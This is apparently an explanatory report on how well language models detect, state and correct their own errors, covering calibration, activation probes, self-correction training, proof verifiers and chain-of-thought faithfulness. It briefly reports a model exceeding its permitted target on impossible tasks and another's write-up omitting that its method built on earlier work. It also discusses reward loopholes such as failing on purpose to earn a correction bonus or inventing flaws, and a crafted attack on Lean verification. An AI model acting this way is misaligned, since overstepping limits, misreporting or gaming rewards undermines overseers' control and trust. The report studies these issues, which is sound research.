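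A model that can't complete a task may also go around a restriction instead of stopping. In OpenAI's own test of this, which used difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to work on in 48% of cases when run without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for ordinary users. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. A model that stays within permitted limits may still report its work inaccurately. In InnovationEval, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but its write-up didn't mention that the method was based on earlier work.

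## Does a model know when it is likely to be wrong?

A model knows to some extent when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers can often predict from a reasoning model's internal activity whether its answer is right, but the confidence a model states can be almost useless as a guide to whether it is right. Most tests also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Leading models of late 2026 differ greatly in how often they guess.

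A model's uncertainty can show up in the confidence it states, in how much its answers vary over repeated attempts, and in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. These three signs can disagree. On the egg problem, a model might state that it is 95% sure of 9, answer 9 in only six of ten attempts, and have activations that suggest a 40% chance of being right. Anyone can ask a model for its confidence or repeat a question, but reading activations requires access to the model's internals, so outside researchers mostly study open models.

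### Calibration

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gives a confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 |

The model is well calibrated at 60% confidence and overconfident at 95%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is (40 × 0 + 60 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 200 = 10.5 points, or 0.105.

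Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful for finding its errors. The model got 146 of the 200 questions right, so if it had stated 73% every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but nobody could have used the number to tell which answers were wrong. AUROC is one measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and the model in the table scores 0.60. Poor calibration is easier to repair than a low AUROC, because one can read every "95%" from this model as 80%.

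### Stated confidence at the moment of an error

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence falls when it makes a mistake. Four open models from 2024, none of them reasoning models, solved maths problems in steps. After each step, they gave a percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence in the work so far. Theron kept the problems that each model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first wrong step in each faulty solution. Opus found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked.

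The models' average confidence in their work so far was between 95.1% and 99.9% at the first wrong step, and between 95.5% and 100% in solutions without errors. Llama's confidence fell by at least ten points at 8.7% of its errors, while the other models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6% of theirs. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56, where 0.50 is chance level.

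The models also didn't account for how small chances of error add up over many steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given the steps before it, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But the models mostly gave the whole solution the same percentage as the latest step. The format may partly explain this, since a model that has written "95%" five times is likely to write it a sixth time whatever the step contains.

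Theron then cut solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced the model's percentages with either 95% or 10%, and had the model continue. Sound solutions received the same treatment. These are the percentages that ended in a right answer:

| Model | Faulty start, 95% planted | Faulty start, 10% planted | Sound start, 95% planted | Sound start, 10% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
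| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

The models rarely expressed doubt themselves, but they reacted to planted doubt. Phi-4 changed most, though its figures rest on only 25 problems. The planted doubt did harm where the work was sound. Llama gained 10.2 points on faulty starts but lost 13.0 on sound ones, so planting doubt helps it overall only if more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the steps the doubt comes after are wrong. An extra instruction to re-examine the work whenever confidence fell below 50% raised Llama's corrections to 32.5%, but only 53.4% of its sound starts then ended in a right answer.

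So these models could correct some of their errors but had almost no ability to detect when an answer needed correcting. This may not be true of reasoning models, which express doubt far more often, or of the much larger models of 2026.

### Answers that vary

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since the birthday is in autumn. Any one of these answers could pass for knowledge, but the disagreement among them shows that the model was guessing. The model can't use this signal in an ordinary conversation because it answers only once.

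Widely varying answers are good evidence that a model doesn't know, but similar answers are weaker evidence that it does, because a model can repeat the same error across attempts. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3, never the correct answer, 1.

### Reading correctness from activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. In its simplest form it calculates

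p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for examples with the property in question and low for the rest. The language model itself doesn't change.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether intermediate answers in a chain of thought are correct. They used QwQ-32B and five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model find the answer in each piece and compare it with the true one. They then trained the probes to predict the result of that comparison from the reasoning model's last-layer activations at the end of the piece.

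For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 on competition maths and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across all models and tests. The probes generally worked better on larger models. They worked much worse on an ordinary Llama model than on a reasoning model built from the same base, so training on long chains of thought probably strengthens the signal they detect.

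The signal also appeared before the model gave its answer. On the maths problems, the probe's accuracy was about 65% when the model was a tenth of the way to its next answer and 79% at the end. Around 77% of this model's answers were right, so a probe that always predicted "right" would have been about as accurate as this one was at the end, but its AUROC would have been only 0.5, the same as chance.

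Probes didn't always carry over to other kinds of problem. One trained on competition maths did as well on grade-school word problems as a probe trained on those problems. On the harder AIME problems, its AUROC fell only to 0.76, but its calibration error rose to 0.28, perhaps because it was trained on problems that the model usually solved. A probe trained on word problems scored 0.56 on logic puzzles, close to chance.

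Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to decide when the 8-billion-parameter model should stop reasoning. Once the probe gave an answer more than an 85% chance of being right, software ended the reasoning and submitted that answer. The model scored 88.2% instead of 88.6% and used about 24% fewer tokens. With a 90% threshold, it used 19% fewer tokens and lost no accuracy. So the model often kept working after its activations indicated that it had the right answer, which explains some wasted thinking. The experiment didn't test whether the signal could help the model repair a wrong answer.

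It is also uncertain whether the probe detects a mistake in a particular answer or the kinds of problem that the model usually gets wrong. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would help to distinguish the two.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the information. The probe learned its weights from thousands of answers labeled right or wrong, and later parts of the model may not combine the activations in the same way. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes reasoning models that don't abstain on unsolvable problems, even though they have internal information that the problems can't be solved. Similarly, some people felt less sure of their wrong answer to the bat-and-ball question but didn't redo the sum. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model behaves differently.

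### The hidden critique mechanism

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, did this with four open reasoning models. They first planted arithmetic errors, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in the models' reasoning. In one example, the error carried through the chain of thought to a wrong answer of $20, but the model then gave the right answer, $18, without mentioning a mistake.

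On grade-school word problems, the three models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected the error within the reasoning in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected the error in its reasoning. Tests that grade only the final answer, such as von Recum and colleagues' test of planted errors, count both kinds of recovery.

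Phan and colleagues attribute these silent recoveries to a hidden ability to detect errors. To check whether the models had memorised the answers, they used new, unpublished problems. To check whether the models had ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem afresh, they hid the question and left only that reasoning. Silent recoveries still occurred in both tests. But a model that writes the sums out again in its final answer may get 3 + 4 right this time without having detected the earlier error.

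The stronger evidence comes from changing the activations. The researchers ran the same questions with and without a planted error, and kept pairs in which both final answers were right. They averaged the difference in activations while the model wrote its final answer:

v = average of (h with a silent recovery − h without a planted error)

They call v the critique vector. In two of the models, the vocabulary entries closest to it included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". Adding v to Qwen3-4B's activations as it worked raised its accuracy on word problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting v lowered it to just over 50%. Adding v also helped the models find errors in other solutions, though only by about five percentage points on a set of olympiad-level problems.

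A probe could distinguish almost perfectly between runs where the answer followed faulty reasoning and runs where it didn't. Both kinds of run ended in right answers, so the probe was not predicting whether an answer was wrong.

The effect nearly vanished when the models made their own mistakes, with silent recoveries on at most 1.9% of problems. Because most of the models' reasoning was right, a fairer measure counts only cases where the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion. By that measure, the models recovered 0% to 11% of the time, still far less often than after a planted error. Adding the critique vector to ordinary AIME runs gained at most two problems out of 30 and changed nothing in five of the eight comparisons. Phan and colleagues suggest that errors on such problems come from missing knowledge rather than from a failure to check.

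### Why models guess

A model can also have good information about its chances of being right and still answer when they are low. Kalai and colleagues trace this partly to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts false statements about at least 20% of birthdays. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

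Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but scoring usually works against this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and a blank earns 0. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)c

which is above zero only when p > c / (1 + c). This gives the following thresholds:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
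|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing can't lower a test score. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 30. The first leaves those 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses, getting six right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second would score 52 and the first would still score 70.

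*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that human raters, whose preferences also guide training, often favour confident answers over hedged ones. A few tests now discourage wrong answers. First Proof now penalises wrong proofs, and in October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 5% of its Intelligence Index to avoiding wrong answers on a test of factual knowledge and 10% to accuracy on the same test.

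A penalty for wrong answers makes a model more selective about which questions it answers only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. If a right answer earns one point and declining to answer earns zero, a model that estimates a 95% chance for every question would answer them all unless the penalty were more than 19 points. This is one reason to train models for calibrated confidence as well as for right answers.

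### Reasoning training and abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, mixed with answerable ones. Some rest on a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and some lack essential information, such as how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the dog's weight isn't given. The researchers also made unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in existing maths and science problems. The egg problem would become "How many of the boxes are large?"

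An answer counted as an abstention if it expressed ignorance or uncertainty, or pointed out what was wrong with the question. A small language model classified the answers, and its labels matched human judgements in 88% of a sample. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models less likely to decline to answer when they should. They compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a 70-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with the ordinary models they came from. The reasoning models declined 24% less on average, and the drop extended to maths and science, the subjects their training emphasised. When a problem lacked information needed to solve it, they often invented that information and solved the resulting problem.

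The reasoning models expressed doubt more often in their chains of thought than in their final answers. Giving s1.1 a larger thinking budget raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but it didn't abstain more often, and on one set of maths problems it abstained less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The 24% figure is rough because it rests on only two direct comparisons between reasoning models and their originals.

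A separate comparison suggests that training with verifiable rewards is one cause of reduced abstention. Tülu 3's developers released the versions of the model from each stage of training. The earlier stages mostly improved abstention, though not on questions with missing context, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced it. This fits the scoring argument, since such training usually gives no reward for a justified "I don't know".

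In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when the prompt described when to do so, with little increase in needless abstentions. The models could evidently detect more unanswerable questions than they normally flagged.

### How often leading models guessed in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so declining to answer lowers it. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from Artificial Analysis' later report on GPT-6.2:

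| Model | Reasoning effort | Published (2026) | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Max | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that "High" was the top setting available for Argon, so Google's low rates don't simply reflect a choice to test its models at less than full effort.

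The 59% rate leaves out every question GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly, so it doesn't mean the model gets most questions wrong. The word "guessing" is also a little misleading, because it covers both a model that has learned a false fact and one that makes up a date, and only the second could have detected that it should abstain.

A low guessing rate can also come with fewer right answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% guessing rate implies that it answered about five in every hundred wrongly and declined the other 37 or so. Artificial Analysis gives Carbon a score of 54 on this test and Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 48. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the results for both Gemini models, Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus would then be the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about 0.6 times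 as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon would be better if it does more.

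## Can training or outside checks make error-catching reliable?

Training makes models better at catching errors but doesn't make them reliable. Outside checks help more, provided the checker doesn't make the same mistakes as the solver. A formal proof checker comes closest to being reliable, although it can't confirm that the statement it checked is the one people meant.

### Training on mistakes and their repair

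People rarely publish a wrong step followed by its correction, so ordinary training text contains few examples. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether adding such examples helps. They trained models from scratch on artificial word problems, in which each step calculates one quantity from earlier ones. A typical mistake is starting to calculate a quantity before knowing the numbers it depends on. They used a program to insert these mistakes into correct solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the right step.

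Accuracy on problems longer than any in training rose from 78% to as much as 95% when each step in the training solutions had a 50% chance of a false start. The models trained on the same amount of text as before, so they saw fewer problems. Training on these mistakes didn't teach them to make more. A model trained with a 20% chance of a false start at each step went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem.

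Error detection was easier to achieve than correction. A probe could tell from a model's activations, with 99% accuracy overall, whether a quantity was ready to calculate, even when the model had been trained only on flawless solutions. But when software used the probe to send the model back to redo suspect steps, the model's accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Light fine-tuning on mistakes and repairs didn't teach correction either. The test problems allow only one sort of mistake, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real mathematics.

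### Rewarding a better second attempt

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called SCoRe. The model answers a problem, reads a request to correct any errors, and answers again. During training, a program compares both answers with the answer key.

Rewarding right answers isn't enough to teach correction, because the model can do equally well by giving its best answer first and then repeating it with trivial edits. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts led to exactly this. SCoRe prevents it in two stages:

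1. Training rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those it gave before training. The first answers stay as flawed as they were, so the model has to improve on them to gain anything.
2. Training then rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

With α = 2, the total rewards are:

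| First answer | Second answer | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

Trivial edits earn no bonus, and spoiling a right answer now costs the model heavily. One odd consequence is that a mistake followed by its correction earns more than two right answers, so a model could in theory learn to fail on purpose at first. There was little sign of this in the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition maths problems:

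| Training | First answer right (%) | Second answer right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| Imitating examples of wrong answers followed by right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on one attempt | 61.8 | 59.4 |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |

The model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. Before training, its second attempt changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8% of the problems and corrected wrong answers on 4.6%. After training, those figures were 1.4% and 5.8%. The trained model therefore corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers and spoiled 2.3% of its right ones. If those rates stayed constant, a second attempt would lower the score of any model whose first attempts were right more than about 86% of the time.

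In a successor method from November 2026, Abbasloo and Cheng (*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*) train the model to decide whether an objection is sound. The model answers a question, then argues against its own answer in a separate context, without seeing the answer key. Next, it rules on whether the opposing answer is right and gives a final answer. It earns a point for each right answer and 0.4 for a correct ruling, and a right final answer counts double if both earlier answers were wrong. It loses half a point for abandoning a right answer or for staying wrong after a right objection. Arguing earns nothing, so the model has no incentive to raise weak objections.

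Abbasloo and Cheng tested a new training method on two small open models by confronting them with other models' answers. Before the training, when the model was right and the challenger wrong, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma-2 9B only 25%. When the challenger was right and the model wrong, they ended on the right answer 84% and 93% of the time, so they mostly just gave in. Training with SCoRe made them more accurate but no more likely to keep a right answer when challenged. After the new training, they gave up right answers about 25 and 36 percentage points less often than models with ordinary training. This is progress on the habit of abandoning right answers, which made self-review harmful in 2023, but the test supplies the objection, so it doesn't show that a model would have found the error unprompted.

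### Training a verifier and checking its reports

Both of these methods need a final answer to compare with a key, which a proof may not have. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao and colleagues therefore trained a verifier first and used it to train the prover:

1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and give it a score s′, for a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score.
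2. This reward has a loophole. A verifier that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it has invented the flaws. The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the listed flaws are real and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgement.
3. The prover learned to write a proof together with an assessment of it. The verifier scored the proof, and the assessment earned a reward only if it was accurate.
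4. As the prover improved, its errors became harder to spot. Software collected many verifier reports on each new proof, kept the flaws that most meta-verifier runs confirmed, and used the results to train the verifier further. In the last two rounds, this replaced human scoring entirely.

The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the meta-verifier also produced those scores. Human experts graded the final proofs, which is better evidence. A single model wrote, checked and revised its proofs in a long search, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human scored 90.

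The model typically identified the real flaws in its own proofs when it didn't fully solve a problem, whereas models in the olympiad tests of early 2025 almost never reported failure. But this finding is based on only the four competition problems, out of 24, that it didn't fully solve, and models were still submitting wrong research proofs as complete in 2026.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

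Another option is to train the model to say how likely it is to be right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT had a model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and rewarded it with

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². Suppose p is 40%. Stating 95% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.4 − (0.4 × 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.95²) = −0.14, while stating 40% gives 0.16. Since p² rises with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

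On questions that require combining several facts, this training cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 without reducing accuracy. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers made calibration worse. Users can decide whether to accept an answer based on the confidence the model reports, but the reward doesn't teach the model to abstain, since even an unlikely guess earns a small reward. The training also doesn't correct the model's errors, so a well-calibrated model is still wrong 60% of the time when it reports 40% confidence.

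### When checking is easier than solving

All of these methods depend on someone or something being able to judge the result. Judging is easy when a solution can be tested directly. For example, checking that six large boxes and eight small ones hold 108 eggs takes two multiplications and an addition, however long it took to find those numbers. In computer security, an attack can be tested by running it against the target software. AutoFyn, the harness that Hasan and colleagues also used on olympiad problems, does this with each attack it devises. By September 2026 its developers had submitted 43 vulnerability reports, and the software's maintainers had confirmed 16 of them.

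A written proof can't be run like this. The checker has to follow every step, and rejecting a step may require a counterexample that is as hard to find as the proof itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* starts from the observation that models without special training were no better at checking proofs than at writing them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a well-hidden fatal error in a solution to a First Proof problem. GPT-5.4 had trouble refuting the solution, partly because counterexamples were scarce online. The solution also relied on an assumption that specialists leave unstated, and a checker could object to that instead of the fatal error.

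Some checks can show that a step is wrong but not that it is right. For olympiad proofs, AutoFyn searches small cases for counterexamples and has algebra software repeat the calculations. Hasan and colleagues point out that failing to find a counterexample establishes nothing. They rank evidence from weakest to strongest: a model's opinion of its own work, review by a model in a separate context, tests that a computer can run, independent human grading, and a machine-checked proof.

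### What an accepted proof is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 300 are right. A verifier accepts 90% of the right proofs and 20% of the wrong ones, which makes 270 right and 140 wrong. An accepted proof is therefore right with probability

270 / (270 + 140) = 66%

A second, independent check with the same error rates accepts 243 of the 270 right proofs and 28 of the 140 wrong ones. A proof that passes both checks is right 90% of the time, but the two checks together reject 57 of the original 300 right proofs.

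Now suppose the checks aren't independent. Of the 700 wrong proofs, 105 contain a flaw that the verifier never notices, and it accepts about 6% of the others. It still accepts 140 wrong proofs at the first check, but the 105 will pass every later check too. The table compares the two cases when a proof has to pass every check:

| Checks passed | Right proofs left | Wrong proofs left, independent checks | Share right | Wrong proofs left, shared blind spot | Share right |
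|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 140 | 66% | 140 | 66% |
| 2 | 243 | 28 | 90% | 107 | 69% |
| 3 | 219 | 6 | 98% | 105 | 68% |
| 10 | 105 | 0 | 100% | 105 | 50% |

If the checks all miss the same errors, a second check barely helps, and further checks do harm because they keep rejecting correct proofs by chance while the same wrong ones get through. Someone who sees only that a proof has passed ten checks can't tell whether those checks all miss the same errors.

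Checks by similar models are probably closer to the second case, because the models learned from much the same text and tend to misread a problem in the same way. In First Proof's June test, two systems built on the same model credited results to papers that don't contain them. Naik and colleagues found that a judge often misses a flaw by repeating the faulty reasoning, especially if it would have made the same mistake itself.

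A weak verifier becomes even less reliable when a system keeps trying until something passes, because each wrong attempt is another chance for a mistaken acceptance. If a problem is beyond the solver, all its proofs will be wrong. A verifier with an independent 20% chance of accepting each wrong proof has a 99% chance of accepting at least one out of 20 (1 − 0.8²⁰). Requiring each proof to pass two independent checks lowers this only to 56%.

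### Inside a harness

ProofCouncil, the strongest system in First Proof's June test, shows what a harness adds. As Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe it, each problem goes through these steps:

1. An "author", GPT-5.5 Pro, writes a proof. It also keeps a list of references and a file of research notes, which records failed attempts so that later rounds can build on them.
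2. A "critic", the same model in a separate conversation, looks for gaps and errors.
3. The author revises the proof. It can put questions to a council of three models from different companies, or ask another agent to run calculations.
4. The critic remembers earlier rounds, which lets it follow up its objections. After every three rounds, the software replaces it with one that has no memory of the discussion.
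5. If the critic accepts the proof, a fresh critic reviews it again. The software returns the proof as a solution only if the fresh critic accepts it and the author has marked it as ready.

On problem 10, the critic with a memory accepted versions of the proof in seven rounds, but a fresh critic rejected it every time. The human referees agreed that the proof was incomplete. After several rounds of discussion, a critic may become too ready to accept the author's approach.

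The critics also accepted a proof of problem 8 that relied on a claim its sources didn't support, and rejected every version of a solution to problem 3 that the referees later passed with minor revisions. When Schmitt and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro to judge the proof of problem 8 again, it partly identified the weak point but called for only minor revisions. It recognised that the gap was serious only after it had seen the human solution. So the model could understand the objection but couldn't judge its importance without help, and another critic of the same kind would probably have made the same mistake.

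The extra checking is expensive. ProofCouncil solved six of the nine problems on which it can be compared with GPT-5.5 Pro alone, at about $350 each, while GPT-5.5 Pro solved four at about $12 each. ProofCouncil's author agent also tended to patch the same gap repeatedly instead of changing its approach. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the October version of ProofCouncil used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mixing models from different companies should reduce shared errors, but the test didn't compare this version with one that used a single model.

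Jiang and colleagues designed their harness, Ansatz, to keep a longer record. It stores accepted claims in a graph that shows which claims depend on which. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the software also withdraws everything recorded as depending on it. Failed approaches stay linked to the evidence against them, which should make models less likely to retry ideas they have already ruled out. But another model decides which claims to accept, so an error it overlooks can still spread.

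### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean removes that weakness. Someone writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The model's opinion of its proof doesn't affect the result. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a harness for Coq, a similar checker. When Coq's kernel rejects a proof, the harness sends the model the failing step, the error message and what remains to be proved, and the model tries again. In the earlier example, the share of wrong proofs accepted would fall from 20% to almost zero, and it would matter little whether the model made 20 attempts or 20,000.

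It isn't quite zero, because a file can compile without proving what it seems to. Lean lets users leave a placeholder where a proof should be, or add an axiom. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of online tools for Lean, gives two pieces of code that compile but fail its stricter verification. A third, built as a deliberate attack, passes this verification but fails when another checker replays the proof through the kernel. The developers had not seen such an attack in real use.

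The larger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what people intended. In Lean, dividing natural numbers rounds down, so 34 / 4 is 8. A careless translation of the faulty egg solution would turn the impossible 8.5 boxes into 8 without warning. Lean would also accept a proof that if 14 of these boxes hold 107 eggs, then all 14 are large. The statement is true only because no mixture of boxes holds 107 eggs.

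A milder version of this problem arose in July 2026 with ProofCouncil's work on Erdős problem 539. Take n positive integers and form a / gcd(a, b) for every pair a and b among them, where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The problem asks how small the number of different results, h(n), can be. Published work had placed it between roughly n^(1/2) and n^(2/3). ProofCouncil proved that

h(n) ≤ n^(1/2) · exp(C√(log n))

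for some constant C, which means that 1/2 is the right exponent. GPT-5.5 then wrote a Lean version of the main parts. That version proves the exponent but not the explicit bound above, so anyone who heard only that the result was "formalised in Lean" could think that the checker had confirmed more than it had.

Schmitt and colleagues read the formal statements themselves to check that these had the intended meaning, and said which part of the result still rested on the written proof. Human experts verified that proof, and the website that tracks Erdős's problems now lists the new bound, with the exact growth of h(n) still open. A proof checker also couldn't have established whether the result was new. Imre Leader announced in 2009 that he and Béla Bollobás had ruled out the exponent 2/3, but Schmitt and colleagues know of no written account of that work.

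ProofCouncil made a more serious mistake on problems mathematicians had sent in. Of 21 outputs the contributors reviewed, two correctly solved an easier problem than the one intended. The critic hadn't objected because it had interpreted the problems the same way as the author. If the same model had translated those problems into Lean, the kernel would probably have accepted both solutions.

The formalisation tool that accompanies Ansatz is designed to prevent this by auditing the formal statement before work on the proof begins. It checks for added assumptions, missing cases and weakened conclusions, then locks the statement so a model can't make it easier later. But an audit of meaning relies on judgement rather than proof, and Jiang and colleagues note that it may be unavailable even when the formal check succeeds. It is safest for someone who knows the problem to read the statement and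 its definitions. These are often far shorter than the proof, so Lean still saves that person most of the checking.

### Fields without an automatic check

Most questions in law, history, medicine or policy can't be stated in Lean, and many have no answer key, which limits training as well as checking. Ye and colleagues used a program that could identify every correct step, SCoRe and its successor used answer keys, and DeepSeek paid experts to score proofs. Training for calibrated confidence also requires knowing which answers were right. Where such judgements are too expensive, developers have to rely on ratings from humans or another model, and a model can learn to get high ratings from either without being right.

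Skills learned on checkable problems may carry over to other kinds of problem. Damani and colleagues found better calibration on kinds of question that weren't in the training, and Abbasloo and Cheng's models resisted wrong objections from new challengers. But the researchers could measure this only on questions with known answers. In Li and Kargupta's comparison of models with people, the models monitored their own work less on open-ended problems than on word problems, which is a reason to doubt that the skills would carry over to open-ended problems.

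Parts of an open-ended answer can still be tested. A program can redo the sums in a policy report, a reader can look up whether a cited judgment says what a legal brief claims, and researchers can repeat an experiment. Like AutoFyn's search for counterexamples, these checks can expose an error without showing that the whole argument is sound. For the parts that can't be tested, a reviewer who works separately from the solver and has different training and sources is more useful than several more opinions from the same model.

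## Does the written chain of thought show how the answer was reached?

A chain of thought shows only part of how a model reached its answer. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its reasoning, the chain usually contains the steps that matter. On easier problems, the chain may leave out what decided the answer and include steps that barely affected it.

A written correction is evidence that a model caught an error only if the correction affects what follows. Suppose a model working on the egg problem writes "14 × 6 = 74, wait, that is wrong, it's 84" and answers 6. If it would have answered 6 anyway, the "wait" is not evidence that it caught an error.

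Faithfulness is how accurately a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. A chain is unfaithful if it contains steps the model didn't use or leaves out something it did use. Researchers can't easily read how the model reached its answer from its activations, so they mostly change the chain or the question and see whether the answer changes.

### Dots instead of words

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested whether a chain of thought needs meaningful words. They trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle about lists of digits. In one version, each entry has two digits, and the model had to say whether any three entries add up to 00, ignoring carries. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three entries add up to 10 and so do the second digits, which leaves 00 once the carried 1s are dropped.

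When the model had to answer immediately, it did badly on long lists, even with five times as much training. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it got every puzzle right. The dots contain no information, but the model still computes at each one. It can add a pair of entries there, check in the next layer whether a third completes the sum, and collect the results when it answers.

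This works because the model can process each pair without the results of the others. Dots can't replace written steps when each step depends on the result of the previous one, as in tracking a ball through 1,000 rearrangements of cups. The model learned to use the dots only when its training included worked solutions that split the puzzle into independent parts. Ordinary step-by-step solutions weren't enough. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from filler.

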